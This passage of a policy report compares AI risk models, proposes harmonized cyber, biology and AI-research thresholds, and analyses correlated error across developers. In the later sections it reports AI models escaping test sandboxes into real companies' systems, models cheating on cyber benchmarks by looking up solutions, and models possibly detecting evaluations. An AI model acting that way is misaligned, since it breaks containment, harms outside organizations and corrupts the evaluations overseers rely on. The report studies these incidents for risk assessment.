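| SaferAI | Expected harm of $30 million a year, of which AI adds $18 million |
| Bayesian network | A 20 percent chance that AI has let attackers outpace defenses |
| PRA for AI | A likelihood between 10 and 100 percent a year, and a severity between $10 million and $100 million |

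A regulator could not tell from these results that the systems are identical. The $30 million figure fits inside the bands, but so would $3 million. The 20 percent measures uncertainty about whether the situation has become intolerable, not the chance of an attack. Converting it into dollars requires knowing how much damage the analyst associates with crossing the threshold. Only SaferAI's developer has separated the harm that AI adds from the harm that would have occurred anyway.

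The developers could fix this problem fairly easily by all reporting the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage per success, each with and without AI, alongside the results of their own methods. The analyst with the Bayesian network would have to add nodes for attempts and damage, and the assessor with the workbook would have to write down estimates before sorting them into bands.

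Developers could also combine the methods by searching for hazards with the taxonomy in PRA for AI, estimating the largest ones with SaferAI's steps, and using a fuller Bayesian network where the steps depend strongly on each other. Jackson and colleagues likewise describe PRA for AI in their workshop paper as a basis on which the other two approaches could build.

### Parts that developers could share

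Developers who can't agree on a whole method could still share parts of one. The workshop's participants suggested sharing taxonomies, sub-models that recur in many scenarios, and templates for reporting test results.

SaferAI's cyber models show how a sub-model could be useful. One covers criminals who break into companies' networks and sell the access to others. Murray and colleagues modeled the break-in closely but only approximated what the buyers do next. They suggest connecting this model to their ransomware model, which already covers a large part of the buyers' actions. Analysts elsewhere could reuse the same sub-models, provided that their inputs and outputs are defined in the same way.

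Templates are probably the easiest part to agree on. Suppose an AI model has a 30 percent chance of solving a task on each attempt. A developer that allows one attempt will report 30 percent, while one that allows five and counts any success will report 83 percent. A template could require developers to report both figures, the tools the model had, the money spent on each attempt and whether the safeguards were on. Without this information, SaferAI's lookup would produce different dollar estimates for the same model because developers tested it differently.

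Shared methods also need consistent terminology. Ziosi and colleagues point out that in cybersecurity, "threat modelling" means identifying threats to a system, while people who manage AI risk sometimes use it for threats that the system poses to society.

Attack taxonomies are much harder to produce outside cybersecurity, and no other field has an equivalent of ATT&CK. MITRE compiled ATT&CK from observations of real attacks, and there have been very few biological attacks to observe. When Anterola and colleagues applied SaferAI's structure to biological weapons in 2026, they found too little evidence to set even a minimum figure. A detailed public catalog of the steps toward such a weapon could also help attackers. Loss of control has no history at all. The taxonomy in PRA for AI may be the best starting point there because it classifies features of AI systems instead of attackers' past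 behavior.

### Several risk models or one

Jackson and colleagues give two main reasons for the workshop's emerging preference for several risk models over one.

There is a convincing argument that different decisions need different risk models. A regulator checking a system against a limit needs cautious estimates, while rough or incomplete estimates may be enough for a company choosing between safeguards. But this doesn't justify letting each developer choose its own risk model for the same decision. A regulator could prescribe one model for checking limits and another for choosing safeguards.

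The other reason is that nobody knows which structure is right, so analysts can learn from comparing several, as climate scientists do. Jackson and colleagues suggest averaging the results, as weather forecasters do. But the forecasters' technique gives more weight to models that have predicted well, and risk models of AI catastrophes have no such record. The three proposals are also not very independent, because they share sources and rely heavily on expert judgment. The workshop paper's eleven authors include contributors to all three, so they could be expected to see a place for each.

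Analysts can use several risk models and still compare systems if they apply every model to every system. The table shows hypothetical results for two developers.

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Risk model 1 | $30 million | $45 million |
| Risk model 2 | $200 million | $260 million |
| Risk model 3 | $8 million | $6 million |

B's system has a higher estimated risk than A's under two of the three risk models, and a regulator would want to know why the third gives a different result. But if A reported only the result from risk model 2 and B only the result from risk model 3, A's system would look 33 times as dangerous as B's.

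The strongest practical argument for a single method is that producing estimates takes so much of experts' time. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts to recruit nine, each of whom had to make about 50 estimates, twice, for one scenario. Experts could not do this for several methods, dozens of scenarios and every new AI model. Jackson and colleagues also acknowledge that limits set in advance will probably require simpler and more repeatable risk models than exploratory research does.

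As a reasonable compromise, every developer could use the same simple risk model for every release, which would make routine comparisons possible. About once a year, a separate team could apply a second model with a different structure to all the developers' systems, which would sometimes reveal that the first model had ranked their risks incorrectly.

### Checking the risk models

Researchers have proposed partial tests for models of AI catastrophes because nobody can check these models against historical records the way insurers can check flood models.

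To test whether a reviewer would notice bad estimates, Murray and colleagues asked a cybersecurity expert to check 12 probabilities, three of which they had falsified along with the reasons given for them. The expert objected to all three. This suggests that a competent reviewer can spot bad estimates, but the test involved only one reviewer and covered attacks without AI, about which much more is known than about attacks that use it.

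Analysts can also vary each input to see how much the result changes, which shows where better data would help most. Jackson and colleagues want to adapt seven validity tests from other fields. For example, analysts would ask whether a network covers the whole threat and would have predicted later incidents. A risk model could pass most of these tests and still be wrong about the level of risk.

Experiments can test individual steps. In the water example, the analyst thinks AI doubles the chance of getting into a network, from 0.125 to 0.25. Researchers could give AI to a random 200 of 400 volunteers and ask all 400 to break into a simulated network. If the analyst is right, about 25 people should succeed without AI and 50 with it, a difference that would rarely arise by chance. But the experiment would not measure how many criminals will try or how much damage they will do, the numbers SaferAI's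 experts disagreed about most.

Data on real crime provide a broader test of risk models. One of SaferAI's ransomware models predicts that each criminal group will make substantially more attacks once AI can solve all of BountyBench. Murray and colleagues think the increase should be large enough for companies that track cybercrime to notice. If it doesn't appear, analysts will have reason to doubt the model. The test is imperfect because defenses and criminals' habits are also changing, and as more criminals use AI, it becomes harder to know what would have happened without it.

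### The objection of false precision

Some workshop participants doubted that the available data justify detailed risk models, because added detail can give a false sense of accuracy. The way errors multiply supports this concern. If a risk model multiplies ten probabilities and an expert is typically wrong by a factor of two on each, the product is typically wrong by a factor of about nine when the errors are independent, because they partly cancel. If the expert overrates AI in general and every estimate is twice the true value, the product is about a thousand times too high. SaferAI's simulation draws each of an expert's numbers independently, so the range it produces for that expert would be far too narrow in the second case.

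Murray and colleagues reply that publishing numbers lets experts see exactly where they disagree. Two experts who both call a risk "significant" may have very different levels of risk in mind. If one publishes an estimate of 50 attacks a year and the other 5,000, they can see what they need to resolve and what evidence might settle it. A prediction that AI will increase damage tenfold is also much easier to prove wrong than a prediction of "significant" damage.

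This is a good reason for researchers to publish numbers, but a weaker one for regulators to enforce limits with them, because a number can be useful in an argument and still be too unreliable a basis for deciding whether a company may release a product. Using bands doesn't solve this, because a regulator still has to decide which band is unacceptable, and a small change in an estimate can move a system across that band's boundary.

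Developers could help keep readers from trusting an estimate too much by rounding heavily, giving a range that allows for correlated errors, and listing what they left out. "About $30 million a year, plausibly between $3 million and $300 million, excluding accidents and attacks by governments" is clumsy, but it would be more useful to a regulator than "$29.7 million" or "moderate".

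## Translating company thresholds into one measure of harm

A shared risk model gives developers a common way to calculate risk, but it doesn't settle how much risk is too much. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, published in July 2026, Anterola and colleagues looked for limits that every frontier developer could adopt. They define a harmonized threshold as a common minimum together with a shared procedure for measuring whether an AI model has reached it. A company may still set a stricter limit. The researchers tried the idea on cyberattacks, biological weapons and the automation of AI research, and the results were very different.

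### Three companies' cyber thresholds

Google DeepMind defines its cyber threshold by outcome, so a model crosses it if it helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale. OpenAI's "High" threshold concerns ability, and a model reaches it if it removes bottlenecks to larger cyber operations, for example by carrying out whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Anthropic's February 2026 policy had no cyber threshold, and none of the four later revisions listed in the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), up to version 3.4 in July, added one.

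In April 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each released a model with restrictions, but an outsider could not tell whose were stricter. OpenAI classed GPT-5.5 as High, added safeguards and started a trusted access program. Anthropic's Mythos Preview did better than GPT-5.5 on the same simulated attack. Anthropic had no cyber commitment for that result to trigger, but it restricted access anyway. *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that a group of organizations securing critical software got access to Mythos, while Anthropic's generally available models block most cyber work.

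### The expected-harm calculation

Anterola and colleagues use SaferAI's basic structure of attempts, chance of success and harm per success. They divide worldwide cybercrime into ten kinds of attack and calculate the harm that AI adds to each:

added harm = attempts without AI × proportional rise in attempts × chance that an extra attempt succeeds × harm per success × exposure multiplier

The exposure multiplier depends on how the developer releases the model and is 1 for ordinary public access. The table shows the calculation for public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview.

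| Kind of attack | Attempts a year without AI | Rise in attempts | Chance an extra attempt succeeds | Harm per success | Added harm a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing and account takeover | 80 million | 20% | 12% | $10,000 | $19.2 billion |
| Common malware | 20 million | 15% | 12% | $20,000 | $7.2 billion |
| Business email fraud | 2 million | 15% | 20% | $250,000 | $15 billion |
| Ransomware, smaller companies | 500,000 | 10% | 30% | $550,000 | $8.25 billion |
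| Ransomware, large companies | 50,000 | 10% | 60% | $4 million | $12 billion |
| Data theft, large companies | 25,000 | 10% | 60% | $4 million | $6 billion |
| Four kinds of elite attack, such as disrupting infrastructure | About 3,300 | 2–5% | 1% or less | $50 million to $10 billion | $0.25 billion |

The total is $67.9 billion a year. Only two of the inputs come from outside sources. The baseline is the earlier estimate of $500 billion a year in worldwide damage, and the 60 percent chance of success against large companies is based on Mythos Preview completing a simulated attack in 6 of 10 runs. Anterola and colleagues set nearly all the other numbers themselves, and chose the figures for attempts and damages so that the ten kinds of attack would add up to $500 billion.

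The test result affects only two rows. If p is the share of runs that a model completes, the total in billions of dollars is:

added harm = 49.9 + 30p

The estimated harm is $49.9 billion for a model that never finishes the simulated attack, $55.9 billion for GPT-5.5, which finished 2 of 10 attempts, and $79.9 billion for a model that always finishes. The test separates mediocre hackers from excellent ones, but its result can raise the estimate by at most 60 percent, so the method distinguishes poorly between AI models. In practice, success rates at phishing and fraud would also differ between models, but Anterola and colleagues hold them fixed.

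They also use a test score in a way it may not support. The simulated attack starts with the attacker already inside the network, which nobody defends. Anterola and colleagues list a chance of success for each phase of such an attack, taken from SaferAI's model of ransomware against smaller companies. Multiplying these chances gives 8.4 percent, about a seventh of the figure in the table. They report this discrepancy but do not resolve it.

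The formula also counts only extra attempts, although criminals who would have attacked anyway can use AI too. If existing attempts in the first six rows succeeded as often as the extra ones, that would add $96.5 billion, more than doubling the total.

Another problem is that the total mostly measures fraud, although it is translated from a company's threshold for catastrophes. Anterola and colleagues compare the total with $1 billion, the property damage that makes a single incident catastrophic under California's law, though they say they use that figure only as a rough yardstick for yearly harm. The first four rows, which consist of millions of small crimes, account for 73 percent of the total. Only two of the ten kinds of attack have an average harm above $1 billion, and under the model, AI would add a successful attack of those kinds about once in 380 years.

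### Exposure multipliers

The multiplier for each release condition has several parts:

multiplier = access × capability kept × volume × detection failure + leakage

As an example with invented percentages, suppose a company's vetting lets through 10 percent of would-be attackers. The model keeps 90 percent of its usefulness to them, rate limits halve how much they can do, and monitoring misses 40 percent of what they try. Multiplying these four fractions gives 0.018. If theft and stolen accounts add 0.002, the multiplier is 0.02 and the added harm is $1.36 billion. Tightening the vetting so that only 7 percent get through would bring the added harm to just under $1 billion. Leakage through theft and stolen accounts is added separately, so good vetting cannot make up for weak security.

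Anterola and colleagues assigned multipliers without measuring any of these parts. Their multipliers for trusted access were 0.001 for the least skilled attackers and 0.09 for states, whose agents can pose as legitimate customers. The next table gives the added harm at the central baseline and at both ends of its 90 percent interval.

| Release condition | Multiplier | $100 billion baseline | $500 billion baseline | $1 trillion baseline |
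|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 2 | $27.2 billion | $135.8 billion | $271.6 billion |
| Public access | 1 | $13.6 billion | $67.9 billion | $135.8 billion |
| Public access with safety filters | 0.45–0.6 | $7.9 billion | $39.3 billion | $78.7 billion |
| Trusted customers only | 0.001–0.09 | $0.06 billion | $0.32 billion | $0.63 billion |
| Internal use only | About 0 | Under $0.01 billion | Under $0.01 billion | Under $0.01 billion |
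| Largest overall multiplier that keeps harm under $1 billion | | 7.4% | 1.5% | 0.74% |

The last row gives the target for safeguards. At the central baseline, a company would have to cut attackers' effective use of its model to about 1.5 percent of what public access allows. The target varies tenfold across the interval. For example, suppose vetting were the only barrier and an auditor tested it with fake applications. By the 3/n rule used earlier, the company would have to reject about 200 in a row to show that it met the target at the central baseline, 40 at the low baseline, and more than 400 at the high one.

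The conclusion that public access exceeds $1 billion is much more robust than the target because it holds even at the low baseline. The calculation ignores defenders' use of AI, but even if that prevented all the added harm in the first four rows, $18.25 billion would remain, or $3.65 billion at the low baseline. However, Anterola and colleagues did not vary the assumed rise in attempts. At the low baseline, the added harm from public access would fall below $1 billion if every rise were one-fourteenth as large, for instance if phishing attempts rose by 1.4 percent instead of 20 percent.

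Trusted access passes at all three baselines, but this result is fragile. At the high baseline, it would fail if the multipliers were 60 percent larger. It would also fail there if the estimate included the attackers who were already active, which would raise the estimate from $0.63 billion to about $1.6 billion. Anterola and colleagues therefore treat trusted access as something for auditors to check.

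### A trigger based on a test

Koessler and colleagues suggested deriving capability thresholds from limits on risk, such as a cap on how far an AI system may raise the likelihood of a certain amount of damage from cybercrime. The dollar model here cannot supply such a threshold because no score on the test corresponds to the limit. With public access, even an AI model that never completes the simulated attack exceeds the $1 billion reference about fiftyfold.

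Anterola and colleagues therefore base their floor directly on the test, a simulated company network called The Last Ones, built by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Its 32 steps would take a human expert about 20 hours. A model triggers stronger safeguards if its rate of full completions is distinguishable from zero. No model released before 2026 had completed the test, so the first completions marked a real change, however much damage cybercrime turns out to cause.

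Every developer would have to run the model with the same software and the same budget of 100 million tokens, the chunks of text that a model reads and writes. Models get further with more tokens, so one that fails with this budget might succeed with a larger one. The software also affects the results. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) reports that only Claude Mythos initially finished the consulting firm's test on a live network, but adding a cheap piece of software closed the gap between the models.

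The published results vary more than the headline figures show. Anterola and colleagues took 2 completions in 10 for GPT-5.5 from OpenAI's report, while AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives 3 in 10. For Mythos Preview, AISI first recorded 3 in 10, then 6 in 10 for a later version of the same model. The table also includes results from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by AISI and CAISI, its American equivalent.

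| AI model | Full completions | 95 percent interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3, a Chinese model planned for open-weight release | 1 of 10 | 0.3–45% |
| GPT-5.5, OpenAI's figure | 2 of 10 | 3–56% |
| GPT-5.5, AISI's figure | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
| Best closed model by August 2026 | 7 of 10 | 35–93% |

Ten runs are too few to rank these models with confidence. If GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview were equally capable, chance alone would produce a gap as large as 2 against 6 about one time in six.

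Anterola and colleagues require the lower end of the interval to be above zero so that the trigger doesn't depend on one lucky run. But with their interval formula, a single completion always puts the lower end above zero, so one lucky run is still enough. The chance of triggering the floor therefore rises with the number of runs. A model that succeeds 5 percent of the time has a 40 percent chance of triggering it in 10 runs and a 92 percent chance in 50.

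Requiring the lower end to exceed 5 percent would filter out lucky runs, but GPT-5.5 would then meet the requirement on AISI's figures and not on OpenAI's. Anterola and colleagues prefer a simple yes or no partly because a specific rate is harder to defend, and this example supports their view. Requiring a larger, fixed number of runs would probably be a better solution.

The bigger problem is that the test has become too easy for AI models. By August 2026, four closed models and Kimi K3 had completed it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Both models in the title broke into it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, the fastest of which took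 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. The testers had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave it a head start.

A floor still works when every leading model is above it, since all of them then need the stronger safeguards, but it no longer helps a regulator tell them apart. Anterola and colleagues planned for this with higher levels for finding unknown vulnerabilities and for breaking into hardened targets. They proposed a separate benchmark for finding unknown vulnerabilities. Zero Energy is a candidate for measuring attacks on hardened targets, though the two newest models have already reached its ceiling.

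### Why biology has no floor

The companies word their thresholds more similarly in biology than in cybersecurity. At the lower level, all three describe help for people with limited skills or resources. But Anterola and colleagues found no defensible floor, because they had no way to measure one. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that the yearly number of attempts is effectively zero, there is no observed completion rate, and the casualties are hypothetical. In cybersecurity, later data can correct a bad estimate of any of these three quantities.

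An attacker must succeed at several stages, from planning to delivery, and AI helps more with some than with others. If planning has a 0.5 chance of success and each of three practical stages has a 0.1 chance, the overall chance is 0.0005. An AI model that made planning certain to succeed would only double that chance, while one that doubled the chance at each practical stage would raise it eightfold. The estimate also depends on how many ways of completing each stage the risk model includes. If one practical stage could be done in three independent ways, each with a 0.1 chance, its chance of success would be 0.27, and a risk model that included only one way would underestimate the overall chance almost threefold.

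The available tests mostly cover the informational stages, where leading models already score near the maximum. Anthropic has run trials covering more of the process, in which experts work with or without an AI model. Participants scored 1.82 times as high with Claude Opus 4 as without a model. With Opus 4.5 they scored 1.97 times as high, just short of the factor of 2 that Anthropic had set in advance as a warning sign. The next model, Opus 4.6, was slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The trials were small and had no published margins of error, and the models may have detected they were being tested, so the apparent trend could be noise. Other companies cannot easily repeat the trials.

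Anterola and colleagues therefore describe only what a floor would look like. Experts would estimate how much AI helps at each stage, though these estimates do not yet exist. The floor would take effect if help with the practical stages pushed the combined increase in the chance of success past a set level, such as a doubling.

Agreeing on wording would have been a poor substitute for a single measure of harm. Anthropic said that, under a literal reading of its threshold for novel weapons, "many models already" gave significant help. A floor based on that wording would have lasted only weeks, because in May 2026 Anthropic changed the test to whether a model could replace one of the few hundred or so specialists whose expertise such a project would otherwise need.

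### Measuring the speed of AI research

For AI that automates AI research, Anterola and colleagues gave up on estimating harm, because nothing like it has happened before. They looked instead for the least demanding limit that the companies had already accepted. Anthropic's threshold was a doubling of the rate of progress, which they read as lasting a year. OpenAI's was progress five times as fast as in 2024, lasting "several months". Google DeepMind's mentions only substantial acceleration. If "several months" means three, the first two imply the same amount of extra progress:

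Anthropic: (2 − 1) × 12 months = 12 months

OpenAI: (5 − 1) × 3 months = 12 months

The proposed floor is progress at least five times as fast as the past trend, over at least three months. Progress is measured on an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines scores on many benchmarks. On Anthropic's version of the index, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 145 and Mythos Preview, released 134 days later, scored 161, a rate of 43.6 points a year. The earlier trend, from Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was 16.4 points a year. Progress was therefore 2.7 times as fast as before, which is below the floor.

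This is the most transparent of the three proposals because anyone with the scores can repeat the calculation. But the two companies' thresholds are equivalent only in the total progress they describe. If Anthropic kept up a pace of 2.7 times the trend for a year, it would gain 20 months of extra progress, more than the 12 its own threshold implied, without ever reaching the proposed floor.

The companies' thresholds also require that AI cause the acceleration, which benchmark scores cannot show. A company that bought far more computing power could exceed the floor without automating anything. Anterola and colleagues think faster progress would be a concern whatever its cause, because it leaves less time to prepare for every other risk.

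The translation of Anthropic's threshold is based on its April 2026 policy, whose wording has since changed. Since July, Anthropic has compared progress with the fastest sustained rate it saw before AI contributed much, as well as with the rate it would expect, which makes the threshold harder to cross. A model can also meet the July threshold without any acceleration if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, a case that a floor based only on speed would miss.

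### What became comparable

If two developers run The Last Ones with the same software, budget and number of runs, a regulator can compare their results, within the limits of chance. A regulator can also compare two rates of progress on the same index. In both cases, the developers use the same measuring procedure, and the value depends on the AI model.

The dollar totals depend much more on how a model is released than on its test results. Going from no completions to ten out of ten raises the estimate by a factor of 1.6, while going from trusted access to open weights raises it by a factor of about 430. Almost all of the difference between two developers' totals could therefore come from multipliers that Anterola and colleagues chose. With their numbers, Kimi K3 with open weights would add about $106 billion in harm a year, and Mythos Preview with trusted access about $0.3 billion. Kimi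 K3 probably is the greater risk, even though it is less capable at hacking, but the size of the gap depends on the assumed multipliers.

Assigning one multiplier to each category also hides differences within it. Two companies with trusted access get the same figure even if one checks its customers far more carefully. Anthropic alone now has three tiers of access for security professionals. The formula for the multiplier is still useful because it shows what each company would have to measure, such as the share of fake customers it accepts and the share of misuse it fails to detect. Until companies publish these measurements, a regulator would do better to compare their test results and release conditions separately than to compare the totals.

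Even measured multipliers would not account for the other models available. AISI found in 2025 that open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the leading models in cybersecurity, and the gap has since narrowed. Once anyone can download a model that completes a given attack, restricting access to another model with the same ability prevents much less harm, but the formula would still lower the restricted model's harm estimate by the full amount.

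## Correlated error under a single methodology

Suppose five AI developers use the same method and all report that AI adds little to the risk of attacks on water utilities. Together, the five reports could be worth little more than one as evidence, because an error in a shared figure would affect them all. A regulator couldn't remove that error by averaging the estimates, or rely on one developer to notice a danger that the others missed because of it. The error would cancel out if the regulator were comparing two systems.

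### What five estimates are worth

Suppose n developers estimate the same quantity, such as the yearly number of attacks. Each estimate has variance σ², and the errors of any two have correlation ρ. The variance of their sum is made up of n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, each equal to ρσ²:

variance of the sum = nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²

Dividing by n² gives the variance of the mean:

variance of the mean = σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

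The mean of m independent estimates would have variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective number of independent estimates:

effective number = n ÷ [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

The table applies this to five developers. The last column assumes that a single estimate is typically wrong by a factor of ten and the regulator averages the logarithms of the estimates.

| Correlation | Variance of the mean | Effective number of estimates | Typical error of the average |
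|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2σ² | 5 | Factor of 2.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.6σ² | 1.7 | Factor of 6 |
| 0.9 | 0.92σ² | 1.1 | Factor of 9.1 |

The effective number of independent estimates never exceeds 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the estimates' errors, however many developers there are. At a correlation of 0.5, even a thousand estimates are worth less than two independent ones. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, derived such limits for sources whose errors are jointly normal, and found that dependent sources are worth the same as some smaller number of independent ones.

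Adopting common figures can greatly increase the correlation between developers' estimates of the same quantity. In the earlier example where most of their separate error became shared, the correlation would rise from 0.26 to 0.97. Five developers' estimates would then be equivalent to 1.0 independent estimates instead of 2.4.

Correlated estimates also look more reliable than they are. At a correlation of 0.9, the five estimates in the table would typically lie within about a factor of two of their average. A reader who assumed they were independent would calculate from this scatter that the average was accurate to within about 40 percent, but it would typically be wrong by a factor of nine.

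Correlated error also affects yes-or-no answers. Suppose a regulator thinks an AI system is as likely as not to exceed a risk limit. Suppose also that each available method passes 90 percent of acceptable systems and 20 percent of those that exceed the limit. If five analysts using methods with independent errors all pass the system, the chance that it exceeds the limit falls to about 1 in 1,800. If all five apply one method identically, the chance falls only to 18 percent, the same as after a single pass.

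### Failing together

Nuclear engineers often describe common-cause failures with a beta factor, the fraction of a component's failures that come from a cause that also affects other components. A shared method can be a common cause of failure for AI developers, because all their release decisions depend on it.

Suppose each of five developers has a 10 percent chance of missing a dangerous pathway. The table shows how the beta factor changes the outcome.

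| Share of misses with a common cause | Average number of developers that miss the pathway | Chance that at least one misses it | Chance that all five miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 20% | 0.5 | 36% | 2% |
| 100% | 0.5 | 10% | 10% |

Even a beta factor of 20 percent makes it 2,000 times as likely that every developer misses the pathway as it would be if their errors were independent. If a common scenario list omits the pathway and developers look no further, the beta factor is close to 1. Criminals who discover the pathway can then exploit it through every developer's model at about the same time.

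But the table also gives one reason to share a method. If one unprotected model is enough to cause a catastrophe, a regulator should care most about the chance that at least one developer misses the pathway. That chance is about four times lower when all the developers succeed or fail together.

Simultaneous failures are worse than the same number of separate failures when harm grows faster than the number of failures. Repair crews who can restore one city's water may not be able to restore five cities' water at once. A government that orders a company to withdraw a faulty AI model also needs a sound model that users can switch to. If harm grew with the square of the number of developers that missed the pathway, expected harm would be 3.6 times as high with a fully shared cause as with independent causes.

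A common-cause failure has already affected how AI developers ran their tests, though not their risk estimates. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models broke into three organizations' real systems during tests. A misconfiguration had left the test environments, supplied by an outside firm called Irregular, connected to the internet. Irregular had also set up Meta's faulty test environment, according to Huo's *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error* (2026). Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) describes a similar incident at Google and cites a report that Irregular ran that test too. Anthropic began looking for such incidents only after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment in a different way.

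### Monoculture and herding

Algorithmic monoculture means that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that this can make decisions worse even when the algorithm is better than what it replaces.

In their model, two firms each hire one candidate. They choose in random order, and each takes the candidate it ranks highest among those still available. A firm can use its own human evaluator, whose errors are independent of the other firm's, or an algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. The theorem has two conditions:

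- When two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, the first choice in either ranking is still better on average than the second choice in that ranking.
- The firm that hires second does better on average if the firm before it used a less accurate ranking.

Under these conditions, for any level of human accuracy, there is some higher level of algorithmic accuracy at which each firm is strictly better off using the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. At that level, the total value of the two hires would still be higher if both firms used humans.

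For example, suppose one of three candidates is excellent and the other two are useless. A human evaluator ranks the excellent candidate first 60 percent of the time, second 20 percent and third 20 percent. The algorithm's figures are 66, 20 and 14 percent. If both firms use humans, one of them hires the excellent candidate 88 percent of the time, because the second evaluator often catches the first one's mistake. If both use the algorithm, the figure is 86 percent, but if only one firm went back to a human, it would slightly lower its own chance of hiring the excellent candidate. An algorithm with figures of 75, 15 and 10 percent would do better than the humans even if both firms used it, so the theorem doesn't mean that sharing an algorithm always does harm.

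The loss may also be small. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a tight bound on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk there.

AI developers don't compete for candidates, so the theorem does not apply to them directly, but they could still benefit from a second independent look. Suppose each of five developers has a 60 percent chance of finding a certain dangerous pathway. If they search independently and share what they find, there is a 99 percent chance that at least one of them finds it. If they all switch to the same better method, which finds it 80 percent of the time, their searches succeed or fail together and the combined chance falls to 80 percent.

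Researchers have made a similar argument about banks. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026), citing Haldane and May (2011), says that banks using the same risk models build up correlated exposures, which look diversified until they fail together.

Market-risk models, which estimate how much a bank could lose on its trades, can also make banks sell at the same time. Suppose five banks each limit their loss on a bad day to €10 million, and their common model estimates that an asset loses 2 percent on a bad day. Each bank can hold €500 million of it. If markets become more volatile and the estimate rises to 2.5 percent, each bank must cut its holding to €400 million, so together they sell €500 million. If those sales push the estimate up to 3 percent, the banks must sell another €333 million. Banks with different models would reach their limits at different times, and some might buy while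 others sold. Using different models would help only partly, since all the banks would see the same falling prices.

AI developers could all concentrate their safeguards on the pathways that rank as most dangerous under the same method and leave the same other pathways unguarded, even though they have no equivalent of a forced sale.

### Where AI risk estimates could share errors

Benchmarks are one source of shared error. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested 22 AI models on 23 cybersecurity tasks and audited how they reached their answers. On average, the models passed 41.5 percent of the tasks but solved only 26.1 percent without cheating. All but one model cheated, for example by looking up published solutions. Analysts who took these scores at face value would overestimate the hacking ability of nearly every model. Comparisons between models would also be distorted, because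 some scores were inflated as much as fivefold and one not at all.

Developers who use the same scenario list will miss the same scenarios. Jackson and colleagues note that analysts have no objective criterion for when a set of scenarios is sufficient, so developers who have worked through an official list may see no reason to look for others.

Developers may also consult the same experts, because there are so few. Even different experts may have read the same reports. Suppose two experts each base an estimate on ten equally informative reports, and eight of the reports are the same. Their errors then have a correlation of 0.8, and together they provide only as much information as 1.1 independent experts. *Combining Overlapping Information* studies how a decision-maker should combine opinions that depend on each other.

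Developers who replace scarce experts with language models may get even less independence, because those models also tend to make the same mistakes.

### How similar are language models' errors?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of hundreds of language models. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average. Models that chose at random among the wrong answers would have matched a third of the time. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, the figure was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent by chance.

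Models from the same company or with the same architecture had more similar errors. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even across different companies and architectures. If developers each chose the best available model as an estimator, their estimates might therefore be less independent than if they had chosen mediocre ones.

The same problem can affect test scores. When Kim and colleagues used one language model to grade others, it gave less accurate models too much credit, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake.

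Risk estimates are more like forecasts than multiple-choice answers. Spiro asked three older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, so by the formula above, the three models would be equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters.

This figure probably exaggerates the problem. An error is the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so any two forecasters' errors on an event include the same outcome. Suppose two forecasters scatter their answers randomly around 50 percent, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, on events that happen half the time. Their errors have a correlation of 0.86 even though they share no bias. All three models overestimated how often the events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average,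 which is better evidence of a shared bias.

Adding human experts might not restore much independence. Spiro found that human forecasters' biases before ChatGPT's release followed much the same pattern across five subject areas as the models' biases. Five areas are too few to establish this firmly, but the models could well have learned these biases from human writing.

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) raises a broader objection, that whether models agree "too much" depends on how much agreement one would expect from independent models. Suppose a test has equal numbers of easy and hard questions, and two models each get 90 percent of the easy ones and 30 percent of the hard ones right. Each model is right 60 percent of the time overall, and a calculation from that figure alone predicts that they will be right together or wrong together on 52 percent of questions. They actually do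 so on 70 percent, even if their errors are independent within each group of questions. If models fail together because they learned from the same text, an analyst could look for one with different training, but if the cause is that the questions are hard, only better evidence about those questions will help.

### The case for one method anyway

Separate methods may not be very independent, since AI risk analysts read the same literature and lack the same data. Even climate models with no obvious connection make similar errors. If a regulator allowed five methods, their errors might therefore have a correlation of 0.5 instead of 0, which would make the five estimates only as informative as 1.7 independent ones.

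A single method that many people have examined may also contain fewer errors. Five companies that pooled their budgets could afford better data and more reviewers. The table shows how accurate one shared method would need to be to match the average of five separate ones.

| Correlation between the separate methods | Typical error of each separate method | Typical error at which one shared method does as well |
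|---|---|---|
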